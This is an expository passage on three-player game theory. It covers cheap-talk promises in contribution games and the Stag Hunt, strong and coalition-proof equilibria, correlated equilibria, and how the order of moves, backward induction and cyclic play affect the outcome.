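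It is also an equilibrium for nobody to pay, because a player who pays alone loses 1 and the project still fails. For paying to be worthwhile, player 3 must think the probability that both others will pay is more than 5/6. That threshold is about 48% for player 2 and about 28% for player 1. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which player 1 always pays, player 2 pays with probability 5/6 and player 3 pays with probability 10/21. The project then succeeds only about 40% of the time, and players 2 and 3 get 0 on average.

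If the organizer refunds contributions when the project fails, players no longer risk losing money by paying. A player who pays gets either a gain or 0, while one who withholds always gets 0 because the project needs everyone. No contribution is still an equilibrium, because a single payment would just be refunded. Palfrey and Rosenthal show that a refund never eliminates a pure equilibrium and may add some. In this example it adds the three profiles with a single payer, who gets the money back and has no reason to switch. Palfrey and Rosenthal also show that each mixed equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which the expected number of contributors is higher.

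If the project needs only two contributors, any pair paying is an equilibrium:

| Who pays | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 | 2.6, 1.1, 1.2 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 2.6, 2.1, 0.2 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 3.6, 1.1, 0.2 |

The project needs both payments but not a third, so the third player has no reason to contribute. It is also an equilibrium for no one to contribute, but not for all three to contribute, because any one of them could withdraw and save 1. All three possible pairs of payers give the largest total, 4.9, and are Pareto efficient. The players disagree about which pair should pay because each would rather be the one left out. A player who has to pay will still keep the agreement, because withdrawing would end the project.

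### Aumann's objection

A player in a threshold project will keep an agreement only if they expect the others to do so. It seems natural that the players could create this confidence by talking, since everyone wants to keep an agreement to play an equilibrium as long as everyone else does. The game theorist Robert Aumann challenged this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using a two-player game that Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, present as a Stag Hunt:

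| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hunter 1 hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

When both hunters hunt stag, the outcome is an equilibrium and the best one for both. But a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, because hunting rabbits alone yields 8 instead of 7, and so would also promise to hunt stag. Aumann concludes that the promise gives no information about what the hunter will do, and that the agreement is not self-enforcing.

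A hunter has little temptation to switch to rabbits if the other hunter is certain to hunt stag, but hunting stag is risky if the other might not. It is the better choice only if the probability that the other hunter hunts stag is above 7/8. A third hunter makes this condition stricter. Suppose that all three must hunt stag to catch one, and that a rabbit hunter gets 7 plus 0.5 for each of the others who hunts stag. If the others decide independently, each must be more than about 94% likely to hunt stag for hunting stag to be the better choice.

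Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of a promise. It is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Aumann's hunter makes a promise that is self-committing but not self-signaling, and the games above provide examples of other combinations:

| Promise | Would the speaker keep it if believed? | Would a speaker who meant to break it want to be believed? |
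|---|---|---|
| Player 2 or 3 promises to pay in the contribution game | No | Yes |
| A hunter promises to hunt stag in Aumann's game | Yes | Yes |
| A player promises to pay for a project that needs all three | Yes | No |

In the last case, a player who means to withhold gains nothing if the others pay, because the project will fail anyway. Aumann's objection therefore does not apply to that project, though it does apply to some business agreements. Farrell and Rabin point out that a firm would like its rival to accept a proposal to restrict output even if the firm did not intend to restrict its own.

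John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had proposed that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than the others. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* reports that they acknowledged this principle to be a temporary workaround. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Harsanyi as writing in 1995 that Aumann's argument had convinced him to rely only on risk dominance. In Aumann's game, risk dominance favours hunting rabbits, the better choice when the other hunter is equally likely to do either.

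The economist Joseph Farrell replied to Aumann's argument in 1988, before Aumann published it. Charness quotes him as saying that whether the argument holds depends on whether players choose their move or their message first. Farrell found Aumann's criticism compelling if a hunter has already chosen rabbits, since the promise to hunt stag is then just an attempt to influence the other hunter. If the hunter has not yet decided, Farrell thought that "matters are rather unclear". In that case, a hunter who promises stag and expects to be believed does best by hunting stag.

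Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk would still do much to help the hunters coordinate. *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) formalizes the disagreement in a model of a shared language. Farrell holds that listeners should believe any self-committing promise, while Aumann holds that a promise must also be self-signaling to guarantee coordination.

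### Do people keep such promises?

Charness tested both arguments with 252 participants in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with changing partners, and in most sessions one member of each pair first sent the other a written message stating their intended choice. One version of the game multiplied Aumann's payoffs by ten, and two others made hunting stag alone less costly. In some sessions, the sender had to choose an action before writing the message, and the receiver knew this. Other sessions had no messages, and a control treatment used a Prisoner's Dilemma.

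| Treatment | Senders who promised the efficient choice | Pairs in which both made it |
|---|---|---|
| Message, then choice | 95% | 86% |
| Choice, then message | 82% | 38% |
| No message | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, message then choice | 79% | 2% |

When the message came first, 94% of the senders who promised the efficient choice made it, so the receivers were right to trust the message. The result barely changed with how much a player lost by hunting stag alone. In the control, a Prisoner's Dilemma, senders who promised to cooperate did so only about a tenth of the time, which shows that the participants were not simply keeping their word.

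Reversing the order had a large effect, as Farrell expected, although the wording of the message also changed, from "I intend to play" to "I indicate that my play is". The six groups that chose before writing, which produced the 38% figure, varied widely. Two almost always made the efficient choice, two soon almost never did, and two remained mixed. When Charness counted each group as a single observation, the results differed significantly from those of groups that wrote the message first, but not from those of groups that sent no message.

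An earlier experiment in Manchester supports Aumann. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had both players announce their intentions simultaneously by computer. In a game with the same structure as Aumann's, pairs agreed on the efficient choice 130 times, but both players then made it only 32 times (25%). In a similar game, where a player who makes the safe choice gets the same payoff whatever the other does, pairs kept 137 of 148 such agreements (93%).

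The two games differ in risk as well as in the credibility of promises. With Clark and colleagues' payoffs, the efficient choice is worthwhile in the Aumann-style game only if a player believes there is at least a 7/8 chance that the other will also make it, compared with 4/5 in the other game. Some players may therefore have broken agreements because of the greater risk. However, players behaved much the same in the two games when they could not communicate, which is evidence against this explanation.

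Charness later ran the Manchester payoffs with his own procedure, and 84% of pairs reached the efficient outcome, so payoffs alone cannot explain the difference between the two experiments. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that handwriting may be more credible than a computer message, and that the participants may have held different beliefs about one another. He does not settle which of these matters. Together, the experiments contradict the strict claim that such promises carry no information, but also show that people may break most of the agreements they make.

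Credible promises do not ensure a good outcome either. Clark and colleagues tried a third game in which players had a positive incentive to announce their intentions truthfully. Players announced the efficient choice only 48.5% of the time, and pairs tended to settle on the worse but safer equilibrium, often by agreement. The payoff was 900 in that equilibrium and 1,000 in the better one, so players may have thought the gain was not worth the risk.

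Theorists have since found conditions under which players do reach the better equilibrium. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) cites a 2004 result by Baliga and Sjöström that, in Stag Hunts where players know only their own payoffs, talking beforehand creates a new equilibrium in which both hunt stag with high probability. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) models players who can observe imperfect signs of each other's preparations and revise their plans before acting. If players occasionally make small mistakes, the probability of the better outcome approaches 1 in every equilibrium as these observations become cheaper and more precise, even when the safe choice is risk dominant.

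## When two players gain by leaving together

An agreement that no single player wants to break can still fail, because two players may do better by breaking it together. Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues (2014), in *Whom are you talking with?*, study a game with this problem, which they call the *coalitional prisoner's dilemma*. Each of three players chooses X or Y:

| Choices | Payoffs | Total | Who gains by switching alone |
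|---|---|---|---|
| All X | 8 each | 24 | Nobody |
| One Y, two X | 0 each | 0 | All three |
| Two Y, one X | 16 to each Y player, 0 to the X player | 32 | The X player |
| All Y | 4 each | 12 | Nobody |

All X and all Y are both pure equilibria, and every player prefers all X. A player who leaves all X alone drops from 8 to 0. If two players switch to Y together, their payoffs double to 16 each, and the third player gets 0. Neither of the two wants to switch back, because either one who returns to X alone also gets 0.

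The profiles with exactly two Y players have the largest total payoff, 32. If payoffs were money and contracts were binding, the players could choose such a profile and share the total equally, for about 10.7 each. Without enforcement, the X player would switch to Y and everybody would get 4.

### Strong equilibrium

Aumann proposed the strictest test of an agreement, *strong equilibrium*, in his 1959 paper *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by changing their choices together while the other players keep theirs. In a three-player game, the test covers seven groups: each player alone, each pair, and all three together.

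Turocy's game has a strong equilibrium at (A, A, A), because each player gets their highest possible payoff there. *Coalitional Rationalizability* (Ambrus, 2006) gives an example in which the players' interests conflict. Three voters can replace the status quo S with A or B if at least two of them vote for the same alternative. Voting reduces each voter's payoff by some amount less than 1.

| Voter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Payoff from S |
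|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each outcome can result from an equilibrium. In one, everybody stays at home, because a single vote changes nothing. In another, voters 1 and 3 vote for B and voter 2 stays at home. In a third, voters 1 and 2 vote for A and voter 3 stays at home. Only the third is a strong equilibrium. In the other two, voters 1 and 2 could both gain by together voting for A, their favourite outcome.

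Many games have no strong equilibrium, and the coalitional prisoner's dilemma is one of them. Two players would gain by leaving all X together, and all three would gain by leaving all Y together. In the only other equilibrium, each player chooses X with the same probability p. Choosing X gives a player 8 if both of the others choose X, for an average of 8p². Choosing Y gives 16 if exactly one of the others chooses X and 4 if neither does, for an average of 32p(1 − p) + 4(1 − p)². These averages are equal when 9p² − 6p − 1 = 0, so p = (1 + √2)/3, or about 0.805. Each player then gets 5.18 on average, and all three would gain by moving to all X.

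The contribution game with equal returns has no strong equilibrium either, because two players could leave its only equilibrium by both contributing, and each would gain 0.2. This is a weak objection to the equilibrium, because each of the two would then gain another 0.4 by withholding and so would abandon the plan.

### Coalition-proof equilibrium

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, therefore count only the deviations that a group's own members would keep to. They have in mind players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. The definition starts with one player and builds up, as Moldovanu (1992) sets out in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*:

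1. In a one-player game, a choice is coalition-proof if it gives the player the highest payoff.
2. In a two-player game, a profile is self-enforcing if each player's choice is a best response to the other's, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. It is coalition-proof if no other Nash equilibrium is better for both players.
3. In a three-player game, hold one player's choice constant and look at the two-player game that remains for the other two. Do this for each player in turn. The profile is self-enforcing if the remaining pair's choices are coalition-proof all three times. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing profile is better for all three players.

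In the coalitional prisoner's dilemma, suppose that player 3 chooses X. Players 1 and 2 then face this game:

| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses X | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Y | 0, 0 | 16, 16 |

Both players choosing X is an equilibrium of this game, but so is both choosing Y, which gives each of them a higher payoff. The outcome in which all three players choose X is therefore not self-enforcing.

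If player 3 chooses Y instead, Y is dominant for players 1 and 2, so both choosing Y is their only equilibrium. The players are interchangeable, so the same is true of every pair, and all Y is self-enforcing. The mixed equilibrium is not self-enforcing, because two players who both switched to Y would raise their average payoff from 5.18 to about 13.7 and would not want to switch back. All Y is therefore the only coalition-proof equilibrium. All three players prefer all X, but two of them would leave it together.

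Ambrus compares this kind of result to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do badly because neither can commit to ignoring their own interest. In the three-player case, all three do badly because no pair can commit to ignoring its joint interest.

Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) also shows that if iterated elimination of strictly dominated choices leaves only one profile, that profile is coalition-proof. In the contribution game, this is the profile in which nobody contributes.

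They derive a similar guarantee for games with strategic complements. If every player benefits when the others choose higher strategies, the highest equilibrium is coalition-proof, so "all stag" in the Stag Hunt is safe from deviations by pairs. The coalitional prisoner's dilemma lacks strategic complements because a player's gain from choosing Y rather than X does not keep rising as more of the others choose Y. The gain is −8 when neither of the others chooses Y, 16 when one does and 4 when both do.

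### Private and public talk

The case against all X assumes that two players can make a plan without the third. Grandjean and colleagues study games in which only some players can talk to each other. They call a group's announcements self-committing if each member who trusts the other members would want to carry out their own announcement, whatever they believe about outsiders.

For a pair, only "we will both choose Y" passes this test. A promise to both choose X fails because a member who expects the outsider to choose Y would get 16 by choosing Y and 0 by choosing X. For the whole group, "all X" and "all Y" both pass.

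The players can therefore credibly agree on all X if they can only make public announcements, but not if pairs can also talk privately, because any pair could then undo the agreement.

Private talk alone doesn't support all X either. Suppose everybody told both partners "X" and then chose X. One player could instead tell a single partner "Y", and the two of them would switch and get 16 each. A player who has heard only "X" can't rule out that the other two have made such a plan. Grandjean and colleagues show that in every symmetric equilibrium with credible messages, the players ignore what they hear and choose Y. Their laboratory subjects largely behaved as this analysis predicts.

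Aumann's objection to promises does not apply to the public announcement. A player who intends to choose Y gains nothing by persuading both of the others to choose X, because everybody would then get 0. But that player would like one of them to choose X and the other Y, and so has a reason to tell them different things in private.

Coalition-proof equilibrium is therefore too pessimistic about all X when players can talk only in public. *On Perfectly Coalition-proof Nash Equilibria* defends the assumption by arguing that real players can almost always find some way to communicate and that nothing can stop groups from coordinating. This argument is more convincing for three firms in one industry than for three strangers in a laboratory.

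### Team matching pennies

Some games have no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. One example is *team matching pennies*, in which players 1 and 2 each win 1 and player 3 loses 2 if all three coins match. Otherwise, player 3 wins 2 and players 1 and 2 each lose 1. Moreno and Wooders call it the Three-Player Matching Pennies Game, which is easily confused with a common name for the ring game.

The pure equilibria are (H, H, T) and (T, T, H). In (H, H, T), player 3 is already winning, and neither player 1 nor player 2 can produce a match by switching alone. But if players 1 and 2 both switch to tails, all three coins match and they each go from −1 to 1. Neither can do better than 1, so neither wants to switch again. The same argument applies to (T, T, H), with the two switching to heads.

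The only other equilibrium is for all three players to toss fair coins. The coins then match a quarter of the time, so players 1 and 2 each get −1/2 on average and player 3 gets 1. If players 1 and 2 agree to always show heads, they match player 3's toss half the time and average 0. Neither would then deviate alone, because both lose whenever their coins differ.

Players 1 and 2 have to choose the same side without letting player 3 predict which one. They can do this by both following a single coin toss that only they see, but not by tossing coins independently.

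### Correlated equilibrium

In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator gives each player a private instruction, and nobody gains by disobeying, even after inferring what they can about the others' instructions. The ring game's lottery over its efficient profiles is an example. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which a player's instruction gives no information about the others' instructions.

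The mediator need not be a person. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) shows that players reach a correlated equilibrium if it is common knowledge that they all maximize their expected payoffs and their beliefs differ only because they have different information.

Moreno and Wooders extend the coalition-proof test to lotteries. A group may pool its instructions and replace them with its own plan. Such a plan counts against the agreement only if the group's members would stick to it. Exactly one agreement passes this test in team matching pennies. To find it, let m be the probability that all three coins match.

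- **Players 1 and 2** could plan to show heads every time or tails every time. Player 3 shows one of these sides at least half the time, so one of the plans wins at least half the time. Since neither player would leave the plan, the agreement must offer them at least as much, and m is at least 1/2.
- **Player 3** could show heads every time or tails every time, and would then lose only when players 1 and 2 both showed that side. They can't both show heads more than half the time and both show tails more than half the time, so one of these plans loses at most half the time. The agreement must be at least as good for player 3, so m is at most 1/2.

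So m is exactly 1/2. Players 1 and 2 must both show heads half the time and both show tails the other half, or player 3 could lose less often. Player 3 must also show each side half the time, or players 1 and 2 could win more often.

Let x be the probability of (H, H, H). Then (H, H, T) and (T, T, H) each have probability 1/2 − x, and (T, T, T) has probability x. The coins match with probability 2x = 1/2, so x is 1/4 and all four profiles are equally likely.

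No group can improve on this lottery. Player 3's interests are opposed to those of players 1 and 2, so no group that includes player 3 can agree on a change. Players 1 and 2 learn nothing about player 3's coin from their instructions, so they can't win more than half the time.

Each player gets 0 on average from this lottery, compared with −1/2, −1/2 and 1 for players 1, 2 and 3 when all three toss separate coins. Players 1 and 2 therefore each gain 1/2 by talking privately, and player 3 loses 1. Moreno and Wooders (1995), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*, tested the game with players who could chat, and the lottery explained their choices better than Nash equilibrium did.

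### A lottery for the ring game

An even lottery over the ring game's six efficient profiles pays each player 2/3, compared with 1/2 in the mixed equilibrium. A player whom the mediator tells to show heads knows that three profiles are possible:

| Player told to show heads | Possible profiles | What the player wants | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (H, H, H), (H, H, T), (H, T, T) | Player 2 shows heads | 2 in 3 |
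| 2 | (H, H, H), (H, H, T), (T, H, H) | Player 3 shows heads | 2 in 3 |
| 3 | (H, H, H), (T, T, H), (T, H, H) | Player 1 shows tails | 2 in 3 |

A player told to show heads gets 2/3 on average by obeying and 1/3 by disobeying. By symmetry, the same is true of a player told to show tails. The lottery is therefore a correlated equilibrium.

Pairs also can't gain by leaving it together. In any pair, one member's payoff depends on the outsider's coin. If the pair pool their instructions, they can work out that coin a third of the time, and the rest of the time it is equally likely to be heads or tails. That member can be satisfied at most 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of the time, which is no improvement. The three players can't all gain either, because their payoffs already add up to the maximum of 2.

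The equilibrium with three fair coins is a strong equilibrium if the players can only randomize independently. In any pair, one member wants to match or differ from the third player's fair coin and gets 1/2 whatever the pair does, so they cannot both gain. All three players could get more than 1/2 only if players 1 and 2 leaned towards the same side, players 2 and 3 leaned towards the same side, and players 3 and 1 leaned towards opposite sides, which is impossible. The ring game therefore has a strong equilibrium even though it has no pure one. The coalitional prisoner's dilemma has two pure equilibria but no strong one.

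Correlation can help much more when winning with one side of the coin pays more than winning with the other. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, by Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, studies a ring in which each player wants to differ from the previous one. A player gets M for showing tails against heads and 1 for showing heads against tails. With M = 1, this is the ring game with the players and some coin sides renamed. The only Nash equilibrium pays each player M/(M + 1), so the three together always get less than 3, but a correlated equilibrium pays them M + 1 in total. With M = 7, the totals are about 2.6 and 8.

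The players may not need a mediator to reach the efficient profiles. Kleinberg and colleagues report that Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer proved that, when M = 1, players who gradually shift towards better-paying choices approach the cycle of six efficient profiles. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reports that Jordan found a six-sided cycle for another learning rule, fictitious play, in which players best respond to how often the others have made each choice.

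### Dividing a sum by majority

In some games, a pair can break every possible agreement. Suppose three players vote secretly on how to divide a dollar. If at least two vote for the same division, it takes effect. Otherwise, they all get nothing. Ambrus calls this a classic example of a game in which no equilibrium resists coalitions.

If everyone votes for equal shares, players 1 and 2 can both gain by voting for (1/2, 1/2, 0). Player 3 can then offer player 1 a division of (0.6, 0, 0.4), player 2 can respond by offering player 3 (0, 0.5, 0.5), and so on. In any division, the two players with the smallest shares get at most 2/3 between them, so they can always both do better by splitting the whole dollar. Neither has a reason to desert the new plan, because the only other division either could help to pass is the old one, which gives them both less.

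The same problem can arise in a 2×2×2 game. Moreno and Wooders take an example from Einy and Peleg in which each player in effect names a partner. Two players who name each other form a pair, and everyone gets 0 if no pair forms.

| Pair | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 | Who can break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 0 | Players 2 and 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 3, 2 | Players 3 and 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2, 0, 3 | Players 1 and 2 |

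Each of these pairs can form in a pure equilibrium, but the excluded player and the member who gets 2 can then both gain by naming each other. Three such changes bring back the original pair, just as single deviations lead back to the start in the ring game.

Lotteries do not help here. The three players' payoffs never total more than 5, so the worst-off player gets at most 5/3 on average. That player can always form a pair that pays 2 to them and 3 to their partner, and Moreno and Wooders show that neither would want to leave it.

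When payoffs are transferable, a simple sum shows whether any division can keep every pair from leaving. Suppose players 1 and 2 can earn 10 together, players 1 and 3 can earn 8, and players 2 and 3 can earn 6. A stable division must give each pair at least what it could earn without the third player. Adding these three requirements counts every player twice, so the total must be at least (10 + 8 + 6)/2 = 12. If all three can earn 12 together, the only stable division is 6, 4 and 2. If they can earn only 11, no division is stable. In the dollar game, the total would have to be at least $1.50.

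Even then, the rules of bargaining may stop the cycle. Moldovanu studies a procedure in which one player proposes a group and a division, and the members accept or reject it in turn. A player who rejects the proposal makes the next one, and the game ends once every member has accepted. This game has coalition-proof equilibria, provided that players don't condition their behaviour on past offers. If no division among all three would be stable, only a pair forms. In the example with a total of 11, its members get the same amounts as in the stable division, such as 6 and 4 for players 1 and 2. The third player gets nothing and can't make a better offer, because the game ends when the pair agrees.

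### Further objections to coalition-proofness

Coalition-proofness can also select an outcome that all the players would reject. Ambrus gives a game in which each of three players has three choices, and the only coalition-proof equilibrium is for all of them to make their third choice. All three would do better if they used only their first two choices, whichever of the two each player then made. The third-choice equilibrium still passes the test because, in every profile that uses only the first two choices, some pair would gain by leaving together.

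Ambrus therefore lets groups agree to avoid certain choices without settling on a profile. In one version of the dollar game, each player receives an extra $100 if all three vote for divisions that give everyone at least a quarter of the dollar. The game has no coalition-proof equilibrium, but Ambrus's method predicts that all three will vote for divisions of this kind, though not which ones.

Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, objects that players in the theory are short-sighted. The theory rules out any group plan that one member would later change, even if the change would benefit the whole group. Xue illustrates this with a game by Chwe in which two players could move from 2 each to 3 each, and one of them would then make a change that gave both 4. The example is less convincing because the other player could then switch and get 5, leaving the first with 0.

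Xue's other objection is stronger. Once a pair has deviated, the definition of coalition-proofness lets its members deviate again but does not let the third player respond. In one of Xue's examples, players 1 and 2 get 2 each in an equilibrium and can get 3 each by deviating together. Player 3 would then switch too, leaving player 1 with 1 and player 2 with 4. Player 1 should foresee this and refuse to join, but coalition-proofness still rules out the original equilibrium.

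The same objection applies to the coalitional prisoner's dilemma. If two players openly left all X, the third would switch to Y too, and the pair would get 4 each instead of 8. All X would therefore survive the open negotiation Xue has in mind, where players announce their plans and the others can reply. All X fails if the pair can keep their plan secret until everybody has chosen.

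## How the order of moves changes the outcome

As in the coalitional prisoner's dilemma, the outcome of other games can depend on what players see before they choose. When players each choose once, in turn, later players can respond to earlier choices. When players keep revising their choices, the order of revisions can determine whether play ever settles.

### Backward induction

Suppose players move one at a time, everyone sees every move, and the game must end after a limited number of moves. We can solve such a game by *backward induction*, starting from the end. At each position where every move ends the game, the mover picks the one that gives them the highest payoff. Earlier players can predict this choice, so we replace the position with the payoffs it leads to. We repeat this on the shorter game until we have found the first player's best move.

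Backward induction always produces a solution, because a player with finitely many moves has a best one. The solution is pure because no player randomizes. It is also an equilibrium if each player chooses a *plan*, which specifies a move for every position where that player might have to act. Suppose a player switches to a different plan. At the last position where the two plans differ, the original move was at least as good, so restoring it doesn't lower the player's payoff. Restoring the other moves one by one, from last to first, leads back to the original plan, so its payoff is at least as high as the new plan's.

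Results of this kind began with chess. *A three-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria* (Boros, Gurvich and colleagues, 2016) traces them to a 1912 talk by Ernst Zermelo. *On Nash Equilibria in Play-Once and Terminal Deterministic Graphical Games* (Boros, Gurvich and Makino, 2025) credits the general procedure to David Gale and Harold Kuhn, who introduced it in 1953.

A game in turns can also have equilibria that backward induction rejects. *A Counterexample to Conjecture "Catch 22"* (Butyrin, Gurvich and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-player example. Player 1 can end the game with payoffs (2, 3), where player 1's payoff is listed first, or pass the move to player 2, who then chooses between (3, 2) and (1, 1). Player 2 would choose (3, 2), so backward induction has player 1 pass. But it is also an equilibrium for player 2 to plan on (1, 1) and for player 1 to end the game at once.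 Butyrin and colleagues call this a blackmail equilibrium. Carrying out the threat would give player 2 a payoff of 1 instead of 2, but player 1 ends the game before player 2 has to move.

### The ring game in turns

The simultaneous ring game has no pure equilibrium. If the players instead show their coins in the order 1, 2, 3, player 3 shows the opposite of player 1's coin. Player 2 can predict this and wants to match player 3, so player 2 also shows the opposite of player 1's coin. Player 1, who wants to match player 2, gets 0 with either heads or tails.

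The same reasoning solves the other five orders. If the first mover shows heads, the outcomes are:

| Order of moves | Outcome | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 2 | (H, T, T) | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 or 2, 3, 1 | (H, H, T) | 1, 0, 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 or 3, 2, 1 | (H, H, H) | 1, 1, 0 |

If the first mover shows tails, all three coins turn over and the payoffs stay the same. The first mover always gets 0 and the other two get 1, whichever of them moves last. Once the first coin is shown, the player who watches it can be sure of getting 1, and so can the player who watches that player.

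None of these profiles is an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the first mover would gain by turning over their coin while the others kept theirs. In the sequential game, turning it over would lead the others to turn over theirs as well. This works only if the first move is final, because a first mover who could quietly change the coin at the end would do so.

Compared with three simultaneous tosses of fair coins, taking turns lowers the first mover's average payoff by 1/2 and raises each of the other players' by 1/2. No player wants to go first, but they could draw lots. If the first mover then tosses a fair coin, the result is the even lottery over the six efficient profiles, so the players can reproduce that correlated equilibrium without a mediator.

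### When taking turns helps cooperation

Moving in turn does not change the outcome of the contribution game with returns of 0.6. The last mover contributes nothing, whatever the others have done. Contributing earlier could be worthwhile only if it led later players to contribute, so the second mover also contributes nothing, and then so does the first.

In the project that needs a minimum number of contributors, worth 3.6, 2.1 and 1.2 to players 1, 2 and 3, later moves do depend on earlier ones. If the project needs all three payments, the simultaneous game has one equilibrium where everybody pays and another where nobody does. When the players move in turn, a last mover who has seen two payments will pay, since the project is worth more to every player than the 1 that paying costs. Expecting this, the second mover pays after seeing one payment, and so the first mover pays too. In all six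 orders, backward induction leads to the cooperative outcome, which has the largest total payoff and is Pareto efficient.

Nobody ever paying is still an equilibrium in plans, but it requires the last mover to plan to withhold even after seeing two payments, which would give up a gain. Backward induction rules out that plan for the same reason it rules out blackmail.

The order also determines how much each player has to trust the others. When all three choose at once, player 3 needs the most confidence that the others will pay. In the order 1, 2, 3, player 3 sees the other payments before choosing, so only players 1 and 2, who need less confidence, have to rely on anyone else. Putting the players with the most to gain first therefore makes cooperation less risky, although backward induction predicts the same result for every order.

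If the project needs only two payments, the first mover free-rides. If the first mover withholds, the project needs both of the other players, so they both pay. If the first mover pays, the second mover can withhold and leave the last mover to complete the project. The project is completed either way, so paying would only cost the first mover 1.

| First mover | Who pays | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 |
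|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Players 2 and 3 | 3.6, 1.1, 0.2 |
| Player 2 | Players 1 and 3 | 2.6, 2.1, 0.2 |
| Player 3 | Players 1 and 2 | 2.6, 1.1, 1.2 |

Each of these outcomes is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so the order of moves determines which of the three pairs pays. Moving first is worth 1 here but is a disadvantage in the ring game. The advantage depends on the first mover being unable to pay later. If everyone could pay at any time before a deadline, the others could wait too, and a player who declared a refusal to pay would not be committed to it.

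Taking turns can also lead players away from the outcome they all prefer. In the coalitional prisoner's dilemma, suppose the first mover chooses X. If the second mover also chooses X, the last mover does too, and everyone gets 8. But if the second mover chooses Y, the last mover does too, to get 16 instead of 0. The second mover therefore chooses Y, and the first mover gets 0. A first mover who chooses Y gets 4, because the other two then do best by choosing Y. Backward induction therefore leads to all Y, with 4 for each player, even though all X is an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The third player's chance to respond protects all X only if that player moves after the other two. Here the first mover can't change X later, so the other two can exploit it.

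### Order without observation

The order in which players choose matters only if it affects what they can see before choosing. If the players in the ring game write down their choices in the order 1, 2, 3 and reveal them together, they are playing the simultaneous game. Player 2 does not know what player 1 wrote, so player 2's plan cannot depend on it and is just heads or tails. Each player has the same two options and the same payoffs as before, so the equilibria are the same.

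Letting only one player see the first move may not be enough to create a pure equilibrium. Suppose player 1 moves first and only player 3 sees the coin. Player 3 always differs from player 1, so player 2 wants to differ from player 1 too, while player 1 wants to match player 2. Players 1 and 2 are therefore playing matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. They each get 1/2 on average, and player 3 always gets 1.

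### Games whose positions can repeat

Backward induction starts from the last move, so it can't be applied directly to games where play can return to an earlier position and go on forever. Dénes Kőnig and László Kalmár strengthened Zermelo's result to cover such games between two players with directly opposed interests. Both players then have optimal plans that are *stationary*, meaning that a player always makes the same move at the same position, however play got there. Butyrin and colleagues report that two-player games of this kind always have a pure stationary equilibrium, even when the players' interests are not directly opposed.

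With three players, the guarantee fails. Vladimir Gurvich and Vladimir Oudalov found a four-player counterexample in 2014, and Boros and colleagues then found a much smaller one with three players. It has seven positions, three of which are end points:

| Position | Who moves | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Player 1 | Go to A or C |
| A | Player 2 | Stop at End 1 or go to B |
| B | Player 2 | Stop at End 2 or go to C |
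| C | Player 3 | Stop at End 3 or go to B |

Play can go back and forth between B and C for ever. These payoffs, which Boros and colleagues give as an example, leave the game without a pure stationary equilibrium:

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| End 2 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| End 3 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Endless play | 11 | 0 | 10 |

The proof has two cases. In the first, player 3 plans to stop at C. Player 2 can then reach End 3, their best outcome, whichever way player 1 goes, so any equilibrium must lead there. End 3 is the worst outcome for player 1, who would avoid it by going to A unless player 2 planned to go on from both A and B. But if player 2 has that plan, player 3 can raise their payoff from 1 to 10 by going from C to B, which makes play endless.

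Now suppose that player 3 plans to go from C to B. If player 1 goes to A, player 2 does best to stop at End 1. Player 1 would then rather go to C, which leads to End 2 or endless play and gives player 1 at least 11 instead of 1. If player 1 goes to C, play reaches B, where player 2 does best to stop at End 2. Player 3 would then rather stop at End 3 and get 1 instead of 0. So in every case some player wants to change their move.

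Player 3's best move at C depends on how play got there. Suppose that returning to any earlier position ends the game and counts as endless play. The game is then finite, so backward induction works. If play comes to C straight from the start, player 3 stops, because player 2 would otherwise choose End 2. If play comes to C from B, player 3 goes back to B and gets the payoff for endless play. Player 2 therefore prefers End 2 to moving from B to C, and End 1 to moving from A to B. Player 1 expects End 1 from going to A and End 3 from going to C, so player 1 goes to A, where player 2 stops. A stationary plan cannot have player 3 stop at C in one case and go back in the other.

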